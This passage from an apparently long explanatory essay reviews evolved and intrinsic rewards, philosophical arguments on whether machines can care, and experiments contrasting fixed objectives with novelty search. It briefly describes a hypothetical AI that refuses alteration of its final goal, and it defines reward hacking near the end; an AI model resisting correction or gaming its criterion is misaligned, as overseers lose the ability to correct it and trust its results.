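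The effect can be large. In a version by Singh and colleagues, the agent couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it, and it wrongly assumed that food would turn up where it had found food before. With a fitness-based reward, it usually got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward function, the agent ate about 409. That function gave almost seven times as much weight to doing something the agent hadn't done recently as to eating.

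The best reward function can even contradict the goal it serves. Sorg built a world in which an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. Agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps had time to learn it but not enough time to benefit, and the best reward function for them made worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function did the opposite. Agents rewarded according to the designer's values didn't switch to fishing until lives were about 40,000 steps long.

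An agent that lives through 10,000 steps of empty boxes needs a lasting extra reward, not just a hint to speed up learning. Engineers use such hints, called shaping rewards, and a standard form of them leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged. But this form has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites, so a hint that boxes are good could fade before the food arrived. Curiosity in animals also seems to work as a lasting reward.

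Fitness is also a sparse signal. Most animals reproduce only a few times but make a huge number of decisions in between. An animal that dies learns nothing from it. In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern compares this to running a business in which the only feedback is whether you go bankrupt. When the company fails, nobody can tell which of its decisions caused the failure.

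### Intrinsic and extrinsic again

From these results, Singh's group argues that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. But neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness by itself, and each makes a meal possible. The search found both rewards in the same way, and the resulting numbers don't distinguish a need from play. Strictly speaking, even eating and sex only predict reproductive success.

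This affects the argument that computers have only the criteria their designers give them. The researchers wrote a rule that counted meals, and a search produced an agent that opened empty boxes for half its life. They never decided that opening boxes was good, yet to anyone watching, the agent would seem to be doing it for its own sake.

The search still needed the fitness function to choose among 54,000 reward functions. Fitness also explains why people love to play, since ancestors who played left more descendants. People didn't choose reproductive success as the criterion, just as rats don't choose to like sugar.

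### Evolving rewards by machine

David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution and learning in simulated creatures in 1991. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the basic design, in which each creature has two neural networks. An evaluation network, fixed from birth, rates how well things are going, and an action network learns from those ratings. Evolution changes the evaluation network from one generation to the next.

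Singh's group tried every reward function on a list, which quickly becomes impractical. Testing 54,000 functions for just one life of 10,000 steps each takes 540 million steps. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which treats each reward function as a small computer program and changes and recombines the programs that work best. In the hungry-thirsty world, this method found a better reward function than the exhaustive search had. When Niekum gave the programs up to four irrelevant variables they could use, progress slowed only a little. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes later work that used similar methods on harder problems, evolving short reward formulas for Atari video games and simulated robots.

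Gwern describes a larger example from the AI company DeepMind in 2018. Thirty agents learned to play capture the flag in a video game. During a match, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, the system replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and altered the copies, including their internal rewards. This outer search selected only for winning, but wins were too rare to teach an agent much about any single move.

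*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) went further by removing the explicit fitness score. Its simulated prey and predators gained energy by eating and lost it by moving, and their energy affected their chances of reproducing and dying. Each animal inherited four numbers from its parent, which set how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. It inherited no skills, so it had to learn its behaviour.

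After almost 500 generations, the prey in every run found eating rewarding. In three of the five runs, most prey had also evolved something like fear, a negative reward for seeing a predator. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding, but they had also evolved a strong liking for one another. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that staying in groups made individual fear less necessary. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators were better at catching them.

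In another world, they replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of an animal's energy. In all five reported runs, the animals evolved to like the sight of pits rather than fear it, probably because uneaten food piled up around the pits. Many animals died there, but the ones that took the risk got enough food to reproduce. So evolved rewards depend not only on danger but also on what else is nearby and what the other animals do. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* adds that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on the others, so their rewards may never stop changing.

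### Learning how to learn

The most impressive recent results come from a slightly different kind of outer search, which keeps the rewards fixed and looks for a better way to learn from them. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that worked out a learning rule by practising on toy problems. The machine also found its own way to base predictions on other predictions, as the agent in the corridor does when it uses its estimate for the next square. The rule then worked reasonably well on Atari games, which had not been part of the practice.

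A larger version, DiscoRL, followed in 2025. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat human-designed learning rules on the standard set of Atari games. It also worked on games that weren't used to discover it, and a version trained on a wider range of environments did better still. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, the rule makes new kinds of predictions, some of which anticipate large rewards. Satinder Singh, who led the work on boxes and thirst, also worked on DiscoRL.

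*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves whole learning rules, written as computer programs, with help from language models. Its definition of a learning problem includes the reward, so the search changes how an agent learns but not what counts as success. DiscoRL also depends on the scores that come with each game. These systems show that machines can take over much of what people used to design by hand, but they are weaker evidence that a machine can find out what is worth wanting.

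### What pain is for

Gwern's essay treats all of this as one pattern. A slow outer process, such as natural selection or bankruptcy, is hard to game but gives little feedback. It shapes a fast inner process, such as a brain or a company's planning department, which learns much faster but can go badly wrong. The outer process acts as a backstop by eliminating inner processes that go too far wrong.

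Gwern uses this to explain why pain hurts. If a body signaled damage with a neutral sensation, like a warning light, the mind could decide to ignore it. People who can't feel pain know that burns and broken bones are bad for them, yet they keep injuring themselves. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that warned such patients of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, some patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again.

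So the information was not enough, just as some of Bechara's patients knew which decks were bad and drew from them anyway. On Gwern's account, pain works because it counts against every plan and the planner can't remove it. People can still accept pain for a good enough reason, such as getting vaccinated. But if their plan is based on a mistake, the pain continues and eventually pushes them to change it.

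The account explains persuasively why an animal shouldn't be able to edit its own rewards, but its description of pain as a "ground truth" is less convincing. Pain is a product of selection, an intermediate signal between fitness and an animal's plans, and it can be wrong. Chronic pain, for example, may continue for years when the animal can do nothing useful about it.

### When the world changes

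Rewards that stand in for fitness work only while the two are correlated. If food had never appeared in the boxes, the agent with the best reward function would have kept opening them until it died, collecting −0.01 instead of −0.05 and ending with a fitness of zero. It could not have detected the problem from its own experience, because it learned from the reward and never saw the fitness score.

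People are in a similar position with food. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce. Hunger and taste still push people to eat where food is plentiful, even when it harms their health. Natural selection can change these tastes only over many generations, while farming and factories changed the food supply much faster. Samuelson and Swinkels give fear of snakes as another example, since many people stay afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless.

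Birth control is the clearest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that people have no instinctive horror of condoms, although a creature that wanted only descendants would have one. Evolution rewarded sex, which used to lead to children reliably enough. Once people could reason well, they found ways to get that reward without having children.

Yudkowsky agrees that a creature that cared only about its descendants is possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would eat once it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. He gives two reasons why evolution didn't produce one. Early brains couldn't make such long-range plans, which fits Sorg's results. Rewards for food and sex also existed long before any animal could reason about the distant future, and evolution can't discard a working design and start again. It was much easier for new reasoning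 abilities to serve the old rewards.

These reasons lead to different expectations about a capable machine. If limited learning were the whole explanation, a machine that could plan far enough ahead would need no rewards beyond its designer's criterion. If history matters too, a machine that acquired other rewards as a weak learner might keep them after becoming a strong one, as people have. Yudkowsky is glad that people kept theirs. Our tastes for novelty, challenge and beauty came from a process that selected only for reproduction, and most of us would not give them up to have more descendants.

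## Is there a reason in principle why computers cannot care?

Singh's agents seemed to care about empty boxes. Several philosophers and scientists think a computer can only seem to care, but for quite different reasons. Some reasons concern feeling, on the view that a computer feels nothing whatever it does. Others concern the function of caring in people, such as picking out what is important. Still others concern origin, because a computer's goals came from somebody else. For open-ended work, only function matters, because a machine that felt nothing and chose none of its goals could still solve problems if it could perform that function some other way.

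### Needs and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, made the classic argument about function.

1. To act intelligently, one has to pick out the few facts that matter in a situation from countless others.
2. In people, needs and interests do this. They shape what a person notices before any reasoning starts.
3. These needs are partly indefinite, and people find out what they needed only when something satisfies them.
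4. A digital computer is always in some definite state and has only a definite list of objectives.
5. So a digital computer can't have the needs that settle what is relevant.

Dreyfus built on the work of Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher who wrote that "a man has values while a machine has objectives." Watanabe argued that any two objects share as many properties as any other two. For example, if membership of any possible group of a swan, a duck and a spoon counts as a property, the swan and the duck share two properties, because they both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. The swan and the spoon also share two, for the same reason. Counting shared properties therefore can't show that a swan is more like a duck than like a spoon unless something makes certain properties more important than others.

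But Watanabe had not explained why human values couldn't be vague objectives, which a programmer could represent as a range on a scale. Dreyfus answered that people don't start with a table of needs, even a vague one. A person feels restless, searches, and recognises what brings relief. A man who falls in love didn't need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and it seems to him that he always had. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) continues this line of thought. It describes how a person turns a vague sense that something is wrong into a commitment by finding words for it, and warns that people who let an AI write for them may skip this step.

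To interpret a remark about a knife, one has to know whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. But recognising the setting means picking out other relevant facts, which depend on a wider setting, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are always already in a situation that matters to them. He concluded that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely, but he was wrong. Language models can now tell from context whether a remark is about a surgeon's knife or a cook's, although they don't get hungry or fear injury. Needs may still have been necessary, since people who had them wrote the text that the models learned from. But in that case a machine can use the results of human needs without having any itself.

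The claim about indefinite needs is harder to test. Reinforcement learning includes a mild version of such needs, because an agent may have to search for a long time to discover what gives it reward. Dreyfus made the stronger claim that the lover's needs themselves change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed. Digital hardware doesn't rule out changing needs, because definite states can record a vague or changing goal.

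Dreyfus also conceded more than his title suggests. He allowed that a digital program working directly on physical inputs could in theory do what the brain does, but said it would need an incredibly complex set of rules that nobody had found. The lack of such rules is a practical obstacle, and training now produces extremely complex rules that nobody wrote. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like ours.

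### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland said more bluntly that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises his reasoning. Some stories make sense only to someone who understands guilt, shame or embarrassment, and a person translating such a story into German has to see what was embarrassing about it. Understanding this requires a self that an experience can diminish. Computers have no such self, so they can't understand the story. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this to the debate about language models, and treats caring and taking responsibility as necessary for any understanding.

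The argument is weakest where it infers that a system must be capable of embarrassment to understand it. A translator needs to know that a guest who wears a pirate costume to a formal dinner will want to disappear, and which German words convey this. A system can learn both from people's descriptions, and language models translate such stories competently. Haugeland could reply that the models find the right words without understanding them. But then his argument no longer gives us a reason to expect any failure, and the dispute is about what counts as understanding.

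*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that words can have a public meaning that the speaker didn't intend, as when someone misspeaks. So a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful even if the chatbot has no intentions. The paper also quotes the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who go much further, saying that a language model can "desire things, and wonder about things".

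The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, gave a tidier version of the complaint.

1. People's needs are the basis of their caring, and they accept goals only in relation to those needs.
2. Computers have no needs.
3. So computers have no real goals, and can't care about anything.

Boden, in *Robot says*, an essay adapted from the lecture, compares AI systems to a character in a Henry James novella to whom nobody has ever really mattered. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her reassurance that robots won't take over because they "certainly won't want to", and her remark that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". Harvey (2024) also writes that the robots "could not care less", but he attributes this to engineers having mostly built AI as tools for people. Engineers chose to do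 this and could choose differently.

The claim that computers have no needs is separate from the claim that they have no feelings, and Boden had separated the two two years earlier. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a 2016 interview published by Oxford University Press, she said that emotions usually involve conscious feelings but are also mechanisms for scheduling actions in creatures with several motives. She thought that programmers could in principle model the scheduling. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether a computer could have the feelings.

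Whether computers could care in principle is still disputed. Ball's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious* describes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's challenge to functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Even if a language model such as Claude has internal states that work somewhat like emotions, this doesn't prove that it feels anything. But the blog post *meh bots* (2018) presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks human motives come from feeling. If the feeling of hunger causes behaviour, it is part of the natural world, and a machine could in principle have it. If it causes nothing, it can't explain why people act.

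Needs are less mysterious. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions* lists some that Boden had in mind, including food, shelter, warmth and sleep. Robots rewarded for keeping their batteries charged have something at least similar. A reader commenting on *meh bots* compared a robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger with a hungry person looking for food. Another reader objected that neither a thermostat nor a stone wants anything, even though a thermostat also acts to reach a certain state and a stone reliably rolls to the bottom of a hill.

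A third reader suggested that to care, a creature must weigh its goals against one another. A *Sphex* wasp drags its prey to the entrance of its nest, then goes in to inspect it. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, and it will keep repeating this while its young go unfed. By this test, neither the wasp nor the vacuum cleaner cares, but a machine that could balance many goals might.

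Boden accused the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of begging the question by assuming that AI systems can care about their own preservation. *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) replies that Boden assumed they can't, and asks what people have that engineers couldn't reproduce. Her argument needs an answer, and pointing out that people have needs isn't enough if engineers can build machines that have them too.

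### Disgust without a stomach

Henry Moss (2016) argues in *Genes, affect, and reason* that what engineers call a robot's emotions are emotions in name only. Human emotions evolved to do particular biological jobs, many of them connected with mating, status and raising children, and they work through hormones, nerves and organs. Computers and robots have no genes and no living body. Because emotion shapes how people think, Moss concludes that robots won't think like people either.

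Moss's main example is Kismet, a robot designed to interact with people. Its makers, Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, gave it artificial disgust to signal that it was rejecting an unwanted stimulus. Moss objects that human disgust comes with nausea and gagging because it evolved to stop people from eating poisonous or rotten things. Kismet couldn't eat, and if its job were to pick up animal waste, it would have to be attracted to the waste, with "joy" as the reward for disposing of it, so calling one of its states "disgust" would be arbitrary.

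This is convincing about disgust, but it shows only that machine emotions would differ from human ones. Moss accepts that people are physical and chemical machines, and he agrees with the neuroscientist Michael Arbib that robots could have "motivational systems" suited to their own goals. A waste-collecting robot, for example, doesn't need nausea to approach waste, avoid falling into it, and stop when a child runs in front of it.

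Moss also makes a claim about function. A robot minding children could call out to a running child to stop, but a mother balances the risk of a fall against the value of play. Without real emotions, he says, the robot would have to calculate every possibility on a crowded playground and would be overwhelmed. He expected robots to fail even at simple conversational questions that a mother or child could answer. Language models, which have no living bodies, now answer many such questions well. Minding children on a real playground is harder, but Moss gives no reason why only a living body could do it.

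His biology also counts against the idea that emotions tell each creature what is good for it. Female salmon exhaust themselves to death reproducing, because their drives serve their genes even when the result is plainly bad for the salmon.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that the difficulty lies in algorithms themselves. They focus on affordances, the things an object lets a creature do.

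1. An object's possible uses depend on what the user wants and what else is at hand. Nobody can list them all, and no rule leads from one use to the next.
2. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its program defines in advance.
3. Organisms keep finding new uses for things, because they have to keep themselves alive in a changing world.
4. So no algorithm can do everything that organisms do.

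A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but knowing that it turns screws isn't enough to work out that it can wedge a door. This argument is only about function, so it doesn't depend on anyone having feelings.

But finding a use for an object doesn't require a list of its uses. People can't list everything a screwdriver is good for either; they discover its uses one at a time. A robot that can pick up any object, push it against any other, and detect when a nut has opened could discover that a heavy engine part cracks nuts. Its programmer would have defined its movements and what it can detect, but not this use. Similarly, an alphabet of 26 letters determines which symbols a writer can use but hardly limits what the writer can write.

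The argument is stronger when applied to recognising a discovery. The robot noticed the open nut because it was already looking for one. If the engine part had made a good doorstop, the robot would have ignored this unless something made it care about doors. An organism has many needs, and almost anything might turn out to serve one of them. That suggests giving a machine a richer set of goals, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can't have one.

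### Choosing one's own problems

According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee holds that a truly intelligent system has its own goals and solves problems for its own sake. Present-day AI solves problems that people choose for their own benefit, so in Lee's view it isn't truly intelligent and is only a surrogate for human intelligence. He says that what a system is made of makes no difference.

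But evolution set human drives, so the objection that somebody else set a machine's drives seems to count against people too. This is awkward for Lee, because he calls brains intelligent while describing them as agents that work for the genes, much as AI works for people. He also notes that brains sometimes pursue rewards that do the genes no good, as in addiction.

He separates the two cases by defining intelligence as the ability of life to solve complex problems for its own replication, and computers don't physically reproduce. The difference is clear, but it is an odd test of intelligence, because a mathematician can spend thirty years on a theorem without doing it to have descendants. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals did reproduce inside the simulation, and selection shaped what they found rewarding. By this standard, they come closer to having goals of their own than a program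 that proves theorems.

Unlike a designer, evolution has no purposes, and it can't change what a living animal wants, whereas an engineer can rewrite a robot's reward overnight. These differences matter for deciding whether a robot's goals are its own or its designer's, and perhaps for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The origin of a machine's drives can't by itself limit what the machine can do or discover. Suppose two robots have identical bodies and code, but a simulated evolution produced the drives of one and an engineer typed the same drives into the other. In identical circumstances, they will behave in exactly the same way. The origin can still have an indirect effect, since an engineer writing rewards by hand might leave out something that a long search would have found, such as a liking for empty boxes.

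### Interruptions

A functionalist can agree that caring has important functions and reply that programmers can reproduce them. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser's complaint that programs lacked emotions and pursued a single goal, while people pursue many at once. Simon observed that a brain can attend to only a few things at a time, yet serves a body with many needs in a dangerous world, and he described how a program could handle the same problem.

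1. It divides a goal into sub-goals. To walk to an address, for example, it walks one block, crosses the road and repeats.
2. It drops a sub-goal when it has succeeded, has done well enough, has run out of time or has run out of things to try.
3. If a new need arises in the meantime, the need joins a queue. This works for hunger if hunger begins well before starvation.
4. Some needs can't wait. So another process keeps watch for sudden dangers, bodily shortages and worrying memories, and it can set aside whatever the program is doing.

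Suppose hunger rises by 1 point an hour and thirst by 2, and each interrupts at 10 points. Thirst will interrupt after five hours and hunger after ten, which suits an animal that can store less water than food.

Simon thought that these interruptions were much of what people call emotion. Experience can make them less frequent. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist rarely does. He also thought that motivation affects learning mainly by controlling attention, so a hungry rat looking for food in a maze can also learn where the electric shocks are. He left feelings out of his theory, and he accepted that it probably didn't explain the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music.

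The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed this line of thought from around 1980. He argued that any intelligent robot with several motives and limited time would need ways to interrupt and prioritise, and that emotional states would arise from these without anyone adding a separate emotion module. His group built MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid with several babies who move about unpredictably. She has to feed them, watch them and keep them out of ditches, but she has only two hands. The program schedules her actions by working out which tasks are urgent, which it can ignore and which it can return to later. Boden called MINDER the best example of a program that models emotion, but regarded it as a model of only certain aspects of anxiety.

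Dreyfus had objected to Simon that emotions accompany and guide thinking throughout, rather than only interrupting it. That is a fair criticism of the interrupt mechanism on its own, but Simon also allowed a goal to include many conditions at once. A hungry gentleman wants food that is properly cooked and legally obtained, and he wants to wear a dinner jacket. Such conditions shape the whole search. Simon's programs were crude, and somebody still has to set the thresholds or find a way for the machine to learn them. But none of this requires genes, a stomach or feelings, which is enough to refute the claim that a computer can't have anything that functions as emotion does.

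### Investigating without curiosity

A machine might also do without anything resembling emotion. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that curiosity is only one way to get useful work done. A sufficiently intelligent machine, it argues, could do the same work by calculation, estimating how much better off it would be for knowing something (the value of information).

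Suppose a machine passes an odd patch of soil. Digging uses 2 points, and there is a 1% chance of finding treasure worth 500. Digging brings in 5 points on average, so it is worth doing. If the chance were 0.1%, digging would bring in only half a point on average, and the machine should move on.

Although discoveries often pay off in ways nobody could have estimated, a machine could study the cases in which idle investigation turned out to be useful, and set aside some time for similar ones. People's hunches about what to investigate also come from past cases, through evolution and experience. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes almost anyone curious, while discoloured soil arouses only a little curiosity. A machine might choose what to investigate better than people do, since they often find a story about an angry god throwing lightning more interesting than the physics of it.

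The essay treats boredom in the same way. A machine whose only goal was to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake, and which had a billion galaxies to work with, could use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, stop when further exploring was no longer worthwhile, and make the best one for the rest of time. It would explore a great deal without any love of novelty, just as the chess program Stockfish already beats the best human players without enjoying its victories.

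This shows that intelligence doesn't require delight in discovery, but not that every machine could manage without something similar. The calculation depends on accurate estimates, and Sorg's agents needed an extra reward for novelty when they couldn't plan far enough ahead. The essay allows that real AI systems may end up valuing some useful habits for their own sake, as people did. Its claim is about what a very capable mind could do, and that claim seems right.

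### Where the ends come from

Interruptions and calculations can help a machine pursue what it wants, but they can't supply its initial goals. The soil calculation relied on an assumed value of 500 for the treasure. The cheesecake machine started out wanting cheesecake, and MINDER's programmers decided that babies should stay out of ditches.

Calculation may even make final ends harder to change. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. Someone offers to alter it so that it wants happiness, and it correctly predicts that it would be glad afterwards. It still refuses because there would be fewer cubes, and the number of cubes is its only standard for judging the change. For much the same reason, people would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes.

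*meh bots* suggests that human motives are special because people can imagine a future, decide whether they like or detest it, and plan accordingly. But liking and detesting are already evaluations. Anyone who chooses a goal needs a standard to choose it by. If they chose that standard too, they needed another standard to do so, and eventually they reach one they never chose, such as a dislike of pain or a liking for company. So it would be unfair to demand that a machine choose its final ends from nothing, since no person has done so.

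Dreyfus's example of a man who falls in love suggests a fairer demand to make of machines. The man began with a general need he hadn't chosen, and experience turned it into a need for one particular person, whom nobody could have named beforehand. A machine might likewise start with ends its designer set and come to want things the designer never thought of.

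## Does a criterion set by a designer limit what a machine can discover?

The argument about machines is that a criterion set in advance by a designer can't guide open-ended work, because nobody can say beforehand what a good result will look like. Researchers have been testing versions of this claim for almost twenty years, first with simulated robots in mazes and more recently with some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

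Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "open-ended". Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, report that people who simulate evolution commonly call a system open-ended if it keeps producing useful adaptations, but they prefer a simpler definition, the continual production of novelty. A program that printed ever longer strings of random digits would meet that definition, though nobody would call its output discoveries. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require the results to be both novel and learnable for some observer, so that studying earlier results helps the observer make sense of later ones. Most people also expect the results to be worth having, and someone or something has to judge whether they are.

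A fixed criterion might be harmless at one stage of discovery and a serious handicap at another. Suppose a chemist wants a glue that works under water. Someone first has to decide that this problem is worth posing. Finding a route to a solution then means working through many failed mixtures, some of which contain an idea that will matter later. Solving the problem means making a glue that holds in a test tank.

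### A maze with a tempting dead end

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal. A corridor runs straight towards the goal but ends at a wall 2 metres short of it. The only route that reaches the goal first leads away from it. The designer scores each robot by its final distance from the goal, and a lower score is better.

| Route | Distance from the goal along the way (metres) |
|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 10, 7, 4, 2, then a wall |
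| Way through | 10, 13, 15, 11, 6, 0 |

A search that starts with clumsy robots and keeps the best scorers will soon fill up with robots that drive into the wall. A robot that has learned the first part of the route finishes 15 metres from the goal, which scores worse than not moving at all, so the search discards it.

The score is a deceptive objective, meaning that it falls or stays flat along the route to success. A distance of 0 metres correctly shows that the robot has arrived, but a shorter distance doesn't always mean that the robot is closer to succeeding. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull and loosens only when you push your fingers further in.

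Designers can protect unusual robots from competition, let the search occasionally accept a worse score, or train the robots on a series of easier tasks first. These standard remedies often help, but a designer who can write the right series of easier tasks already knows roughly how to reach the goal. The problem also tends to get worse as objectives become more ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the score then gives less information about which direction to search.

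### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects robots for doing something that earlier robots didn't do.

1. The designer decides what counts as a behaviour. Here it is the spot where a robot finishes.
2. The program creates a population of 250 robots, each steered by a small neural network, lets each one run for a fixed time, and records where it finishes.
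3. It gives each robot a novelty score, which is the average distance from its finishing spot to the k nearest spots where other robots have finished. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
4. It adds any robot whose score is above a threshold to the archive, so later robots get little credit for going to the same place.
5. It breeds from the most novel robots. The offspring differ at random from their parents, and some have extra connections in their networks, so more complicated behaviour becomes possible over time.
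6. It repeats this until some robot happens to finish at the goal. The program checks for this, but the check has no influence on which robots breed.

In symbols, the novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. For example, let k be 2 and use ordinary distance. The fiftieth robot to hit the wall might finish 0 and 0.2 metres from its nearest neighbours and score 0.1. A robot that wanders off the wrong way might finish 3 and 5 metres from its nearest neighbours and score 4. The search breeds from the wanderer, whose offspring may get further along the way through.

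Lehman and Stanley compared this with a search for the objective, keeping the software and settings the same and changing only the score. They also tested a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could.

| Test | Selecting for the objective | Selecting for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | Solved in 40 of 40 runs |
| Robots tested per solution, medium maze | 56,334 | 18,274 |
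| Hard maze | Solved in 3 of 40 runs | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | Solved in 2 of 100 runs | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |
| Walking robot, average distance | 2.88 metres | 4.04 metres |
| Walking robot, best distance | 6.8 metres | 13.7 metres |

When the program picked parents at random, it solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, so aiming for the goal worked no better than choosing at random. The walking robots, which all fall over at first, show why. Selecting for distance favours the ones that fall furthest from the start, which doesn't lead to walking. Selecting for novelty favours new ways of falling, and once the easy ones run out, a robot can do something new only by staying up longer.

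Novelty is itself a criterion written by the designers, so novelty search doesn't show that machines discover more without one. The designers also chose to describe each robot by where it finished, which determines whether it has reached the goal. When they described robots by their distance from the goal instead, the search treated robots in quite different parts of the maze as identical, and it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The walls also helped, because without them a robot could always be novel by driving a little further into empty space. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to infer that novelty search is simply better.

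Novelty search also doesn't distinguish discoveries from other new behaviours. After a robot has reached the goal, the program could keep breeding robots that stop a few centimetres away indefinitely, and each would count as new. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that people wouldn't find most of these interesting.

### Breeding a skull

*Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, presents a website for evolving things when it is hard to write down what makes them good. A small neural network drew each picture by computing a shade for every point. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the site bred new ones from those. They could publish the results for other visitors to continue breeding. The site as a whole had no target, but over time people bred recognisable cars, dolphins, butterflies and faces.

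One line of pictures led to an image of a skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people had chosen each one for its own appeal.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tested whether the same software could find such pictures again. They used six pictures from the site as targets and scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target. Each generation had ten times as many candidates as on the site, and the search could run for up to 30,000 generations.

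| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one success with the eye took 4,840 generations. Even the successful runs produced untidy networks. The original crescent came from a network with 7 connections, while the copies needed about 26 because the search had patched the picture together piece by piece.

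Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would not have helped. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would have penalised them even more. That seems right for any measure of resemblance, but the argument doesn't cover a score for something else, such as symmetry, which might have rewarded the ancestors too.

The comparison is also less fair than it looks. The skull became a target only because somebody had already found it by chance. Visitors never had to produce a skull, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the same one again from scratch. They answer that Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures, even if it couldn't reproduce a particular one. Searching without a target is therefore also a poor way to reach a chosen result, but it is a good way to find something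 valuable.

That result gives the argument about machines some support. By choosing whatever looked good to them at the time, people on Picbreeder reached images that a search for a distant target could not. The experiment doesn't show whether the people were essential or whether a model trained on their choices could have replaced them.

### After 2011

These experiments are old and used tiny networks, but later work is relevant to what went wrong. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes a search that rewards robots for ending up away from where the recent trend predicts. In the paper's most deceptive maze, searching for the objective never succeeded in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded 48 times and surprise search 67 times.

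*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) tests a method that doesn't measure novelty in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. New behaviour emerged as a by-product of the environment and a different objective function, and the results were competitive with novelty search. The problem in the maze therefore seems to have been the particular objective, straight-line distance to the goal, rather than having an objective at all.

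Other researchers combined novelty with quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible solutions into many niches and keeps the best one in each. In the maze, this could mean keeping the best robot in each region. A robot at the end of the corridor then can't displace one that went the other way, because each is compared only with robots in its own region.

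All of these are automatic rules that designers wrote before the search began. Deception is a serious problem for a search that scores each step by its similarity to the goal, but designers have found several ways around it without giving the machine anything like a sense of what is interesting.

### Jumping without jumping

A deceptive objective specifies the right goal but misleads the search for it. A score can also specify the wrong goal. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman et al. compare it to stories in which a genie grants exactly what somebody asked for.

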